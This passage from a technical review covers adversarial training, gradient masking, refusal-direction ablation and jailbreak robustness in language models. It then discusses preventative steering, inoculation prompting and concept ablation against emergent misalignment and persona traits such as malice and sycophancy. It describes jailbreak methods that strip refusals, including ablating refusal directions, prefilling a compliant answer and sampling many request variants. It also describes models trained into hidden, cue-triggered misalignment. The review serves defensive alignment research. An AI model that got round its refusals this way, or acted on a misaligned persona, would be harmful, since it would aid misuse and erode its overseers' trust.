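Both losses slope upward at $\delta=0$, so the single-step attack jumps to $\delta=1$. The loss there is 1.2 for the flat network and 1 for the bent one, so training on this attack favours the bent network. But the bent network's loss rises to 2 at $\delta=0.5$. A multi-step attack with steps of 0.25 reaches that point and stays there, because the slope is zero. Training on the multi-step attack therefore favours the flat network, whose loss under that attack is 1.2, compared with 2 for the bent network.

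The attack is used here to find weak points, but the bent network's weakness is hidden from it. Wong and colleagues saw the same pattern in real networks. The attacks that succeeded against collapsed networks tended to move pixels only part of the way to the limit, which a full single step never does.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, had already argued that single-step training can produce either a network that resists attacks or one that makes the attacks computed on it weak. They found the second outcome in a large photograph classifier. Attacks computed on an ordinary version of this classifier made a different, undefended network misclassify 39.2% of images. Attacks computed on the adversarially trained version made it misclassify only 31.1%. The undefended network had not learned to resist attacks, so the attacks themselves must have become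 weaker. Tramèr and colleagues compared this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend.

A very small part of a network can make the loss nonlinear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters, where one filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplified tiny pixel changes. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find specific filters that caused the collapse. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) reports that the earlier layers are the most prone to distortion.

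### Whether the loss drives the collapse

In the one-pixel example, training produces the bent network because it has a lower loss. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found that robustness may collapse even without a lower loss to drive it. Pan saved a network's weights at short intervals and found that its robustness collapsed within 75 batches (a batch is the group of images used for one update). A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77% along the straight path from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, but the training loss changed by at most 7.5% and was no lower at the collapsed end.

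Pan concludes that the weights drifted into the collapse and that the training loss did almost nothing to bring them back. That would make the problem broader than the argument against training on detectors suggests, because the network stopped behaving as intended even though collapsing did not lower its loss. But the measurements come from one type of small network. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, accuracy under the training attack doubled during the collapse, so the collapsed state may well have a lower loss once the network reaches it.

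Some remedies reduce the curvature directly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty for gradients that change direction near an image. This prevented the collapse even in runs of 200 passes through the data, but made training about three times slower than plain single-step training. Other remedies use a stronger attack only when needed. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), the network recovered from each collapse after a few batches of multi-step training.

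Pan's own remedy uses the multi-step attack only as a test. After each pass through the data, the program runs this attack on held-out images. If accuracy has dropped more than 8 points below its best, the program replaces the network's weights with their running average. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this safeguard, and none of four did with it. Networks trained with the safeguard scored 50.45% against AutoAttack, a demanding suite of attacks, compared with 50.49% for multi-step training that also averages the weights. They took about half as long to train as the multi-step networks. On this benchmark, training with the faster attack gives about the same protection as training with the slower one, provided that the program uses a stronger attack to check for collapse.

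That test also has to be strong. One collapsed network scored 86% accuracy against a three-step attack, but a ten-step attack defeated it. In one run of Pan's underlying method, even the ten-step score on the held-out images stayed high while robustness on the final test images disappeared. Pan also notes that four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

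### Gradient masking

Catastrophic overfitting is a form of gradient masking, in which a defence works only because attackers cannot get useful gradients from the network. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly.

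In these cases, the masking came from the design of the defence. For example, some designers cleaned up each image with a step $g$ that has no usable derivative, then passed the result to an ordinary classifier $f$. Backpropagation cannot get through $g$, so gradient-based attacks fail. But $g(x)$ is close to $x$, because the cleaned image has to resemble the original. Athalye and colleagues therefore ran $g$ as usual in the forward pass and treated it as the identity function in the backward pass. The resulting gradients were slightly wrong, but over many steps they were good enough to find the weaknesses that the masking had hidden.

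Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs, including a single-step attack that succeeds more often than a multi-step one. Another is that attacks computed on a different network succeed more often than attacks computed on the target itself, even though an attacker with access to the target has more information. The photograph classifier that Tramèr's team studied showed this second sign, misclassifying 26.6% of images under attacks computed from its own gradients and 36.3% under attacks computed from a different network.

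### Stronger attacks and what they cost

The multi-step training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking. They had reported an accuracy of 45.8% on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attack, and Athalye and colleagues could not push it below 47% with theirs. Mądry's team had reason to expect this, because their attack kept ending at almost the same loss when they started it from 100,000 random points around the same image. This suggests that the attack comes close to the true maximum, so the curvature of the loss surface is unlikely to conceal a large weakness.

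This training lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%. It also required a large network. Some small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave every image the same label when trained on the strong attack. Training took about 83 hours when Wong and colleagues ran the original code on their own equipment. Attacks still succeeded on more than half of the images, and the training gives only limited protection against other kinds of changes, such as large changes to a few pixels.

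Tramèr and colleagues tried a less computationally demanding way to keep a network from weakening the attacks used to train it. They computed some of the attacks on other networks whose weights stayed fixed, much as Prasad's team later took probe scores from a frozen copy of a language model. The resulting classifier won the first round of a 2017 competition in which attackers had no access to the network. But Mądry and colleagues note that a multi-step attack with full access reliably defeats networks trained this way. Attacks computed on fixed networks don't get weaker during training, but they aren't tailored to the weak points of the network being trained.

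### Attacking a language model's activations

Developers of language models mainly want protection against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Searching for a new jailbreak at every training step can take thousands of evaluations of the model. Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's activations instead of searching for prompts. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a targeted version, in which a multi-step attack searches for a vector of limited length that makes a harmful response more likely when added to the residual stream. Training then updates the weights so that the model gives the harmless response even with the vector added.

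Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, train without searching for attacks. They estimate a refusal direction from average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Four quite different kinds of jailbreak all shifted activations toward the harmless end of this direction, and resetting the component along it to its usual value for harmful requests made the jailbreaks fail. Ablating the direction should therefore imitate many attacks. During training, they regularly recompute the direction, ablate it whenever the model reads a harmful request, and train the model to refuse anyway. They ablate it by replacing the component along it with its average on harmless requests, because setting the component to zero had seriously damaged performance.

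The model can then refuse only by using other features. Networks often compensate for deletions when developers don't want them to, but here developers want that compensation. However, the model may just come to depend on a new direction, which an attacker can also find and delete. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas and Petrova, 2025) reports signs of this in Llama 2 7B. After latent adversarial training, the model was harder to break with refusal directions taken from other models, but easier to break with its own.

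Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, respond by repeating the ablation. Each of their ten rounds has three steps:

1. They find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. They add it to the directions from earlier rounds and ablate all of them together at every layer.
3. They train the model to refuse harmful requests under this ablation, while keeping its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

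In Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions after training raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 0% to only 1%. In a comparison model, trained with only the latest direction removed in each round, removing all ten raised the share to 97%. The comparison model had also learned several directions that could trigger a refusal, but they did not work independently of one another.

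A harder test is to look for new refusal directions in the finished model and delete those. Coalson and Hong did this with two search methods. Averaged over both methods and four models, the results were:

| Safety training | Harmful requests answered after deletion |
|---|---|
| The original models | 75% |
| Latent adversarial training | 22% |
| Ablating one refusal direction at random layers and positions | 12% |
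| Attacks on the input embeddings | 5.5% |
| Ablating all directions found so far | 2.5% |

The last five of the ten directions were almost inactive when Llama-3-8B processed harmful requests. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds moved refusal into nonlinear forms. Fel and colleagues' small network changed in a similar way when they deleted its forbidden feature often enough. Such a change makes refusal harder to remove, but it may also make it harder to detect with linear probes.

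### How strong an attack has to be

The single-step attack adapts to the network because researchers recompute it for the current weights at every update, but networks still defeat it. Recomputing an attack helps only if the attack can still find the changed network's weak points.

For images, training on a wider variety of changes made little difference. Wong and colleagues thought the random starting point helped because it exposed the network to a wider range of changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by setting each pixel's change in a multi-step attack to its upper or lower limit, so that the network never trained on anything in between. The network scored 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for the usual multi-step training. They also found that a random start makes the average change smaller, and that a slightly shorter single step with no randomness worked equally well. The random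 start failed altogether when they let pixels change by up to 10 instead of 8.

The outcome depended on the attack's strength, meaning how close it came to the worst permitted change. The number of steps needed for a strong attack depends on how large the permitted changes are. Two-step training also collapsed when Andriushchenko and Flammarion allowed larger changes, and *SORA* (2026) describes catastrophic overfitting as more common in single-step training but not confined to it. On the easiest-route view, extra steps make it harder to hide weaknesses from the attack, because a loss surface that misleads ten gradients in a row is probably harder to learn than one that misleads only the first.

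Variety in the training attacks seems to matter more for refusal, because a model can fall back on any direction that training leaves intact. Varied training data may also help. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a 1-billion-parameter model and linked its fragile refusals to the repetitive openings of its training examples. Varied openings spread refusal over more directions and made it harder to ablate.

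Researchers can test an image classifier more severely by adding steps to the attack, but no single scale covers all the ways to attack a language model. Against six kinds of jailbreak, Coalson and Hong's models gave harmful answers 1.6% of the time on average, compared with 2.1% for models given latent adversarial training, a difference that could be due to chance. The results were worse for attacks that the training had not imitated. When an attacker could try up to 7,200 random variations of each request, 12% to 14% of requests eventually succeeded on the two models tested. Llama-3-8B had kept refusing with all ten directions removed, but when the attacker wrote the first few words of a compliant answer, it gave a harmful response more than 80% of the time.

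## Adding a constant vector during training

A network can learn to cancel a constant vector added during training, because the vector is the same at every step and for every input. Attacks in adversarial training change with the network, which makes them hard to cancel. Removing the constant vector after training shows whether the network has learned to cancel it.

The smallest example has one adjustable number, $b$. Researchers add a fixed offset $c$, so the output is $b+c$, and the training data ask for $t$. Before they added the offset, $b$ already equalled $t$ and the output was right. Take half the squared error as the loss. The gradient is then the error itself, $b+c-t$, and with a step size of 0.1 each update is

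$$b \leftarrow b-0.1\,(b+c-t)$$

Every step removes a tenth of the remaining error, so $0.9^n c$ is left after $n$ steps. Gradient descent cancels 65% of the offset in 10 steps and 99% in 44. By then $b$ is close to $t-c$. If the researchers remove the offset, the output is off by about $-c$ because $b$ still compensates for it.

Now suppose the target in the training data is $t+c$. With the offset, the output is correct from the start, so the gradient is zero and $b$ stays at $t$. Without the offset, $b$ would have moved to $t+c$. The offset has therefore kept the network from learning to produce the target on its own, and removing the offset returns the output to $t$.

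Both cases follow from one rule. If the data ask for $t+k$, training stops when $b+c=t+k$, so the output after removal is

$$t+k-c$$

The network learns the difference when $c$ is smaller than $k$, and ends up below its starting point when $c$ is larger. The starting value of $b$ does not appear in the formula, so a network that already outputs $t+k$ would unlearn the extra $k$ if trained with $c=k$. An offset in the opposite direction makes the network learn a larger shift than the one in the data. A language model has many other ways to fit its data, but researchers can test each of these predictions.

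### Persona vectors and preventative steering

The vectors in these experiments mostly represent character traits. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how to find them for traits such as malice (which the researchers call "evil"), sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The researchers prompt a model to give responses with and without the trait, and the vector $v$ is the difference between the average activations on the two sets. When they added these vectors to a model's activations, the model proposed unethical acts, flattered the user or invented facts, depending on the vector.

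Fine-tuning can produce the same traits by accident. In one of Anthropic's examples, training on wrong answers to maths problems made a model more malicious, more sycophantic and more likely to invent facts. The researchers first subtracted the trait's vector after training, which suppressed the trait but made the model less capable. They then tried preventative steering, which replaces $h$ with $h+\varepsilon v$ during fine-tuning only. This kept the traits low, with little or no loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

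Anthropic compares the method to a vaccine and explains that the vector supplies the personality change that fits the data, so the model is under less pressure to make that change itself. This corresponds to the offset example with a training target of $t+c$.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared the two methods on a task where the model also had something useful to learn. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each in 20 question-and-answer versions. They expected this to make the model hallucinate more, because it has no prior basis for stating either a new fact or an invented one. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. Both kinds of steering could bring hallucination back to its starting level, but at the strengths needed for this, accuracy on the new facts was 79%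 with preventative steering and 37% with steering after training.

### When the data do not teach the trait

Chen and Arditi also tried preventative steering on data that would not have caused the trait. They used correct medical answers and answers that the model had written itself. The self-written answers come closest to the offset example with $k=0$, because they ask the model to go on behaving as it already does. Without steering, neither dataset produced the traits. With it, sycophancy and hallucination fell below their starting levels to about zero. (Malice was already there and could not fall further.)

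Absorption can explain this result. The model had to offset the added sycophancy to keep matching its data, and the correction remained when the researchers removed the vector. Relief from pressure cannot explain it, because these data did not push the model to acquire the traits.

In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice, which also leads it to give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. During training, they steered the model away from the direction associated with such answers. The share of misaligned answers rose from 24.2% without steering to 49.7% with it, averaged over three training runs. In one of these runs, steering at half the strength gave 37.8%. Random vectors of the same length gave between 15.5% and 19.4%, so disturbing the model was not enough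 to cause the rise.

A developer who tries to train a trait out of a model by subtracting a fixed amount of its vector may therefore end up with a model that has more of the trait. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that ablating the direction is a different operation and may not have the same effect.

Drake and Eberstadt also steered a model toward the misaligned direction while training it on insecure code, and found no more misalignment than with random vectors. They conclude that steering a model along one direction is not enough to make it misaligned. But a model that had learned to cancel the vector would give the same result, because it should be further from the misaligned persona once the vector is removed.

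### Inoculation prompting

A prompt can have a similar effect to the vector. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put a short instruction asking for the unwanted trait before each training example, and left it out when they tested the model. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

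Inoculation prompting also works on less visible traits. Telling the model during training that it was a "malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. One of these contained insecure code, which the model still learned to write. Developers have since used the method in reinforcement learning too.

The prompt has to describe the trait in terms the model understands. For insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors worked, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention them failed. Tan and colleagues also taught a model to write in capitals when its prompt called it Alice and in Spanish when its prompt called it Bob. Prompts that relied on this association worked as inoculations only after the model had learned it. They argue that a trait is less surprising when the prompt already describes it, so there is less pressure during training to change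 the model in general. McGrath's pirate example rests on the same reasoning.

### Three explanations

Preventative steering and inoculation prompting might work in the same way or in different ways. The network may cancel what researchers add. It may have less to learn because the vector or prompt already accounts for the trait. Or it may learn the trait in full but tie it to the vector or prompt as a cue, so that the trait seems to disappear when the cue does. These explanations make different predictions:

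| Test | Cancellation | Less to learn | Trait tied to a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the trait data with the vector or prompt in place | May rise | Falls | No clear prediction |
| A random vector or an irrelevant prompt | No protection | No protection | Protection |
| Further training of a model that already has the trait | Trait declines | Little change | Little change |
| Restoring the cue, or something like it | Trait returns | No more of the trait than before training | Trait returns |

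Most of the evidence comes from *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Goodfire and the training programme MATS. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 examples of malicious advice. In one, a user asks how to help people become more open to other perspectives, and the response recommends gaslighting and isolating them. For preventative steering, they added the "evil" vector at layer 20 of 28, usually at strength $\varepsilon=2$. For inoculation prompting, they gave each example one of three prompts that asked for cruelty. Another language model then scored the finished model's answers for malice from 0 to 100.

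| Training on the malicious data | Score when starting from the original model | Reduction in a model that already had the trait |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.7 | – |
| Preventative steering | 33.3 | 61.0 |
| Inoculation prompting | 31.6 | 0.7 |

The reductions are relative to further training without a defence. The two methods protected the original model about equally well, but only steering removed much of a trait the model already had. At each strength tested on both models, the amount steering removed was within 2.8 points of the amount it prevented in the original model. The final score therefore depended on the strength of the vector and hardly at all on the starting point, as in the offset example.

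Using the same inoculation prompt for every example worked better than using one of three prompts for each. In a model with a milder form of the trait, single prompts lowered the score by 4.8 points on average compared with undefended training, while steering lowered it by 28.2 points.

Random vectors of the same length as the "evil" vector barely protected the model, which kept 98% of the undefended malice score. Irrelevant sentences, such as one about the speed of light, also gave little protection, leaving 97%. These results are evidence against the idea that any fixed cue protects the model. They are consistent with cancellation, because a network that offsets a random vector is left with an error unrelated to malice. However, some prompts asking for a different trait, sycophancy, did help, with malice scores ranging from 12.1 to 84.0 depending on the wording.

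### How steering reverses the gradient

In the offset example, the push on $b$ at the start of training is $k$ without the offset and $k-c$ with it. If $c$ is larger than $k$, the push reverses. Grant and colleagues looked for such a reversal by measuring the direction in which training pushes the activations $h$, compared with the trait's vector:

$$C=\cos\left(-\frac{\partial L}{\partial h},\,v\right)$$

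A positive $C$ means that the data push the activations toward the trait, and a negative $C$ means that they push them away. Before any fine-tuning, $C$ averaged 0.0122 on the malicious data. Adding the "evil" vector changed it to $-0.0214$, while the inoculation prompts brought it close to zero, at 0.0023. Balsam had described preventative steering as a way to stop the gradient from pointing toward unwanted behaviour, but at this strength it makes the gradient point away from that behaviour.

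The push away from the trait faded during training, from $-0.0226$ to $-0.0040$, as expected if the network was adjusting to the vector. When the team measured the same network without the vector, the push toward the trait had grown from 0.0122 to 0.0308. Likewise, in the offset example, once $b$ has adjusted, there is no push while the offset is present but a push of $c$ when it is absent.

The activations had also moved. With the vector removed, the steered model's activations were 7.0 units further from the trait, measured along the trait's direction, than the original model's. The undefended model's activations had moved 5.7 units toward the trait, and the inoculated model's had moved 2.2 units toward it. The steered model's shift levelled off during training, which suggests that the network had reached a balance between the vector and the data. The network could compensate only up to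 a point, and models trained at vector strengths of 100 or more produced only gibberish.

These measurements are good evidence that the network partly absorbs the vector, but absorption along this one direction does not fully explain the defence. The steered model's activations ended up further from the trait than before training, but its malice score still rose from 0 to 33.3, so some of the malice must depend on something this measurement does not capture.

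Grant and colleagues tested the role of the direction by changing the gradient itself. At every layer, they forced its component along the "evil" vector to point away from the trait, forced it to point toward the trait, or removed it. These runs made a single pass through the data instead of three, so the scores differ from those above:

| Gradient along the "evil" direction | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
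|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.0 | 23.6 | 1.2 |
| Forced away from the trait | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Forced toward the trait | 96.1 | 91.5 | 90.7 |
| Removed | 89.6 | 43.2 | 1.1 |

The direction of the push clearly matters. Forcing the component toward the trait made a model malicious even when the training data were harmless, although its answers also became much less coherent. But removing the component hardly affected an undefended model, which learned the trait through other directions. Goodfire's attempt to delete pirate speech from the gradient failed for a similar reason. Removing the component from a steered model only weakened the defence. The score rose less than a third of the way from 23.6 to the undefended model's 90.0, so something besides the reversed push must have protected the model. Inoculation prompting did not depend on this component at all.

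The reversal also appeared in most of the other traits and models the team tried, but its size did not predict how well steering worked. For hallucination, the reversal was strong, but the score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0. In Llama-3.1-8B, inoculation prompting reduced the malice score to 0.9, while steering reduced it only to 55.8, even though steering changed the gradient more.

### Whether the model has less to learn

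If adding a vector or prompt leaves the model with less to learn, it should also make the model better at predicting the malicious text. Inoculation prompts did so, lowering the average loss from 3.703 to 3.358, whereas neutral prompts raised it slightly. The "evil" vector at its usual strength raised the loss to 3.968, about as much as a random vector did.

Weaker steering did lower the loss, which was smallest at a strength of 0.75. The offset example has such a minimum too. At the start of training its loss is $\frac12(k-c)^2$, which is lowest when the offset supplies exactly what the data ask for. For a real network, the slope of the loss as the vector gets stronger is

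$$\frac{dL}{d\varepsilon}=\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}\cdot v$$

where the sum runs over the tokens. The loss therefore stops falling at the strength where the total push along $v$ changes from toward the trait to away from it. If this direction were the only way to learn malice, a strength of 0.75 should have prevented nearly all of it. In fact, even at a strength of 1 the model reached a malice score of 63.3. The score fell to 33.3 at a strength of 2 and to 2.8 at 9, where the vector supplies far more than the data call for. One plausible reading is that the network learns part of the trait by other routes, and that overcorrecting along the "evil" direction makes up for it.

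Anthropic's explanation therefore fits inoculation prompting better than it fits Anthropic's own method, steering, at the strengths that protect a model well. It may still explain some of steering's effect, because the loss is an average over all the tokens in a response, and a vector could make the malicious words easier to predict while making the rest harder. Grant and colleagues did not measure the loss on the malicious words separately.

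Results on traits that a prompt cannot produce also support this explanation. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on French text written in a letter-shifting cipher, aiming for it to learn French but not the cipher. The model could not write in the cipher when asked, so an inoculation prompt could not elicit it and failed to prevent the model from learning it. The team then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to produce the cipher. They attached the frozen adapter while the model trained on the French data, then discarded it. The model learned to write ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher, although it had never seen an unencoded French word in training.

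Adapters also worked for hate speech, which the model refused to write on request, and for sycophancy in a base model that followed instructions poorly. Preventative steering worked in two of these three cases. In all three, the protection depended on something that could supply the unwanted behaviour during training.

### Whether the trait is waiting for a cue

Random cues give little protection, but a model may still tie a trait to a cue that describes it. Grant and colleagues found signs of this when they varied the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. They trained every model with "You are an LLM chatbot." and then tested it with Qwen's usual system prompt. The change lowered the malice score from 33.3 to 4.8 for the steered model and from 31.6 to 1.2 for the inoculated model, but by only 6.7 points for the undefended model. Most of the malice that remained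 after either defence was tied to the setting in which the model had learned it.

The evidence is stronger for inoculation prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used inoculation prompts while training models on insecure code and two other harmful datasets. The models behaved well on standard questions, but misaligned behaviour returned when they were given a system prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt, even one with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the training responses came from the model itself or included written reasoning.

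A model can also learn such a cue without an inoculation prompt. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with harmless conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The rate rose to 25.0% when they asked for answers as Python strings, which resembled the code in training.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examined which prompts bring back a suppressed behaviour. The best predictor was how similar the model's activations before answering were to those in the inoculated training context. Similarity in wording or meaning was a weaker predictor. The study covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models and does not establish that similar activations cause the behaviour to return.

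Adding the vector back would be a poor test for preventative steering, because the "evil" vector makes even an untrained model malicious. Supplying a trait by means other than a prompt seems to create fewer accidental cues. Riché and colleagues tried prompts that contradicted the inoculation prompt, copied its structure or shared its keywords. These prompts brought the trait back much less often, and more weakly, in models trained with the team's simplest adapter than in models trained with inoculation prompting.

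### The cost to harmless learning

A good defence blocks the unwanted trait and lets the model learn everything else. To measure this, Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious responses in capital letters and checked how much of the model's later writing was in capitals. They measured the two traits on separate sets of questions:

| Defence | Malice score | Capital letters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 99.4% |
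| Steering, strength 1 | 61.1 | 97.2% |
| Steering, strength 2 | 32.5 | 50.8% |
| Steering, strength 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| Steering, strength 9 | 1.4 | 9.0% |
| Inoculation, ten prompts in rotation | 81.4 | 99.5% |
| Inoculation, three prompts in rotation | 32.7 | 54.8% |
| Inoculation, one prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |

With both methods, settings that removed about two thirds of the malice also removed about half of the harmless learning. Settings that removed nearly all the malice also removed nearly all the capitals. The "evil" prompts do not mention capital letters, so they should not reduce what the model has to learn about capitals. But a model that ties everything unusual in its data to the prompt would lose both traits together. Consistent with this, a single prompt that asked only for capitals also cut malice to 18% of its undefended level.

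Grant and colleagues found inoculation much less selective than Tan's team had, and they traced much of the difference to the training recipe. When the model was trained on Spanish answers in capitals, translated from English, a prompt asking for Spanish preserved only 35% of the capitals if the loss covered every token, including the prompt. It preserved 92% if the loss covered only the response, and 98% with the rest of Tan's recipe as well. When the model had written the Spanish answers itself, even Tan's recipe preserved only 58%.

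Adapters have the same trade-off. Across nine experiments, Riché and colleagues found that their simplest adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but lost more of the wanted ones than preventative steering or inoculation prompting did. Versions that learned when to weaken the adapter kept more of the wanted traits but left more accidental cues. The differences between methods varied so much across experiments that the average advantage of any one method is uncertain.

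A vector can also change behaviour that nobody meant to alter. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on data that encourage hallucination and steered them with the hallucination vector. At the highest strength, hallucination scores were still at least 70 out of 100. But on one test, the share of harmful requests that were fulfilled fell from 61% to 22% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 72% to 4% for Qwen2.5-7B. The training data had probably weakened the models' refusals, and steering may have counteracted this. If the hallucination vector also makes models somewhat more willing to comply, a network that learns to cancel it would become more likely to refuse.

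The side effect was sometimes unfavourable. When Tang and colleagues steered Llama with the sycophancy vector while training it on sycophantic data, it fulfilled 11.9% of harmful requests on the same test, up from 8.2%, though its score on a different safety test improved slightly. Each figure comes from a single training run, so changes this small may be due to chance.

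## Removing a direction during training

A network can cancel a constant vector by producing its opposite. It cannot cancel a projection this way, because a projection removes everything along a direction, however much the network puts there. Let $d$ be a direction of length 1. Researchers replace the activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - d\,(d\cdot h)$$

Projecting out the direction $d=(1,0)$ from $h=(3,2)$ leaves $(0,2)$. If training then raises the first number in $h$ from 3 to 10, the result is still $(0,2)$. While the projection is on, the network must either do without the information along $d$ or carry it along other directions.

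The projection also changes the gradient. If $g$ is the gradient that arrives at $h'$ from the later layers, the earlier layers receive $g-d\,(d\cdot g)$, which contains no instruction to write more or less along $d$. The next layer always finds a zero there, so it doesn't learn to use $d$ either. Fel and colleagues derive both effects for a small network in which weights $W$ turn the input $x$ into activations, a projection $P$ removes one direction, and output weights $w$ read the rest. Under gradient descent, the weights change at the rates

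$$\dot w=-PW\,\mathbb{E}[\delta x]\qquad\qquad \dot W=-(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta x]^\top$$

where $\delta$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the output. Both rates contain $P$, so the weights along the removed direction stay exactly as they were. In the remaining directions, $W$ can go on learning from any input feature that correlates with the error, including the one the researchers tried to remove.

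### Two routes to one output

Suppose a network's output is the sum of two routes, each with an input of 1, and the routes' weights are $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0$. The target is 1, so the network starts out correct. Researchers ablate the first route using the projection above, with $h=(w_1,w_2)$ and $d=(1,0)$, and the output drops to 0. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is $(-1,-1)$ before it is projected and $(0,-1)$ after. The second weight therefore grows to 1, while the first gets no gradient and stays at 1. When the researchers lift the ablation, the output is 2.

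The network has learned a new route that avoids the ablated direction, but lifting the ablation makes the output overshoot, as removing an absorbed vector does. The overshoot occurs because the ablation froze the old route's weight without reducing it, so both routes now contribute. If training continues with both routes active, the two weights fall together and stop at $\frac12$ each, so the old route keeps half its weight.

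Fine-tuning often starts before a model has learned the unwanted solution, which corresponds to both weights starting at 0. Ordinary training would raise each to $\frac12$. With the first route ablated, $w_2$ rises to 1 and $w_1$ stays at 0, so lifting the ablation leaves the output at 1. Whether this is a success depends on what the second route is, though the arithmetic is the same either way. Suppose the training data contain insecure code and the first route is a malicious persona. If the second route is a narrow habit of writing such code, the ablation has redirected learning as intended. If it is another malicious persona, the network has compensated for the ablation.

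### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, used projections to influence which of several possible lessons a model learns from its data. Their main test was emergent misalignment from insecure code. They tried to train the model to write such code without making it malicious in general, and without changing the training data or using examples of the malicious answers.

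They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's varies most. They also found directions with a sparse autoencoder. With both methods, they read the texts that scored highest on each direction and chose the directions that seemed to represent misaligned concepts, including some that responded to text about crime, violence or secrets. They projected the chosen directions out during fine-tuning, then tested the finished model without the projection.

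Principal component analysis worked better for this task. It reduced misaligned answers 18-fold in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and 6-fold in a Mistral model with 24 billion, and both models still learned to write insecure code. The models trained with the projection were also much less misaligned than models trained without it on fewer examples of insecure code, when both wrote equally insecure code. This suggests that the projection did more than make the models learn less. Choosing directions by reading the texts worked better than removing random directions or the top-ranked ones.

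The team then tried two multiple-choice tasks in which a misleading clue pointed to the right answer in every training example. In one, the model had to choose the pronoun that fitted the grammar of a sentence, but in training the correct pronoun also matched the gender stereotype of the profession mentioned. In the other, each prompt contained two questions on different topics, and the model had to learn which one to answer. On test examples where the clue pointed to the wrong answer, removing the directions for the clue raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. The sparse autoencoder found better directions on these tasks.

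The method failed when the researchers could not isolate the clue. In one version of the two-question task, one question was about subject-verb agreement and the other about pronouns, and they struggled to find separate directions for such closely related concepts. Reading the texts also takes a lot of human work, and their automated substitute was less accurate. For emergent misalignment, they expect that adding examples of good behaviour would probably work better when developers have such examples.

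Casademunt and colleagues also warn that the removed subspace may be "leaky", so that the model still uses the concept despite the projection. Even a perfect projection rules out only one way of generalising, and the model could learn another bad one that nobody anticipated. For misalignment, any leak was probably not large, because the improvement remained in ordinary use. Their results don't show what the models relied on instead.

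### Whether zero is neutral

The projection sets the component along $d$ to zero, but zero has no special meaning in the residual stream. Suppose the component along a misaligned direction is usually $-4$ on the training text. Setting it to zero then has the same effect as adding 4 in the misaligned direction, so the projection works as preventative steering. If the usual value is instead $+4$, the projection steers the model away from misalignment. Anthropic's persona vectors paper raised this problem, and a reader raised it with the team in the discussion under their post.

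A member of the team replied that any constant would serve their purpose, because a component that never varies carries no information and passes no gradient back. They accepted, though, that the choice of constant could change what the model still has to learn. To find out how much this mattered, they separated the two effects of the projection:

| Version | Activations | Gradients | One model | The other model |
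|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full projection | Removed along $d$ | Removed along $d$ | Works | Works |
| Activations only | Removed along $d$ | Unchanged | Nearly as good | No reduction in misalignment |
| Gradients only | Unchanged | Removed along $d$ | Does not work | Most of the full effect |

In the activations-only version, the program still subtracts $d\,(d\cdot h)$ but treats it as a constant, so the gradient passes through as if nothing had been removed. This amounts to adding a vector at every step, as in steering.

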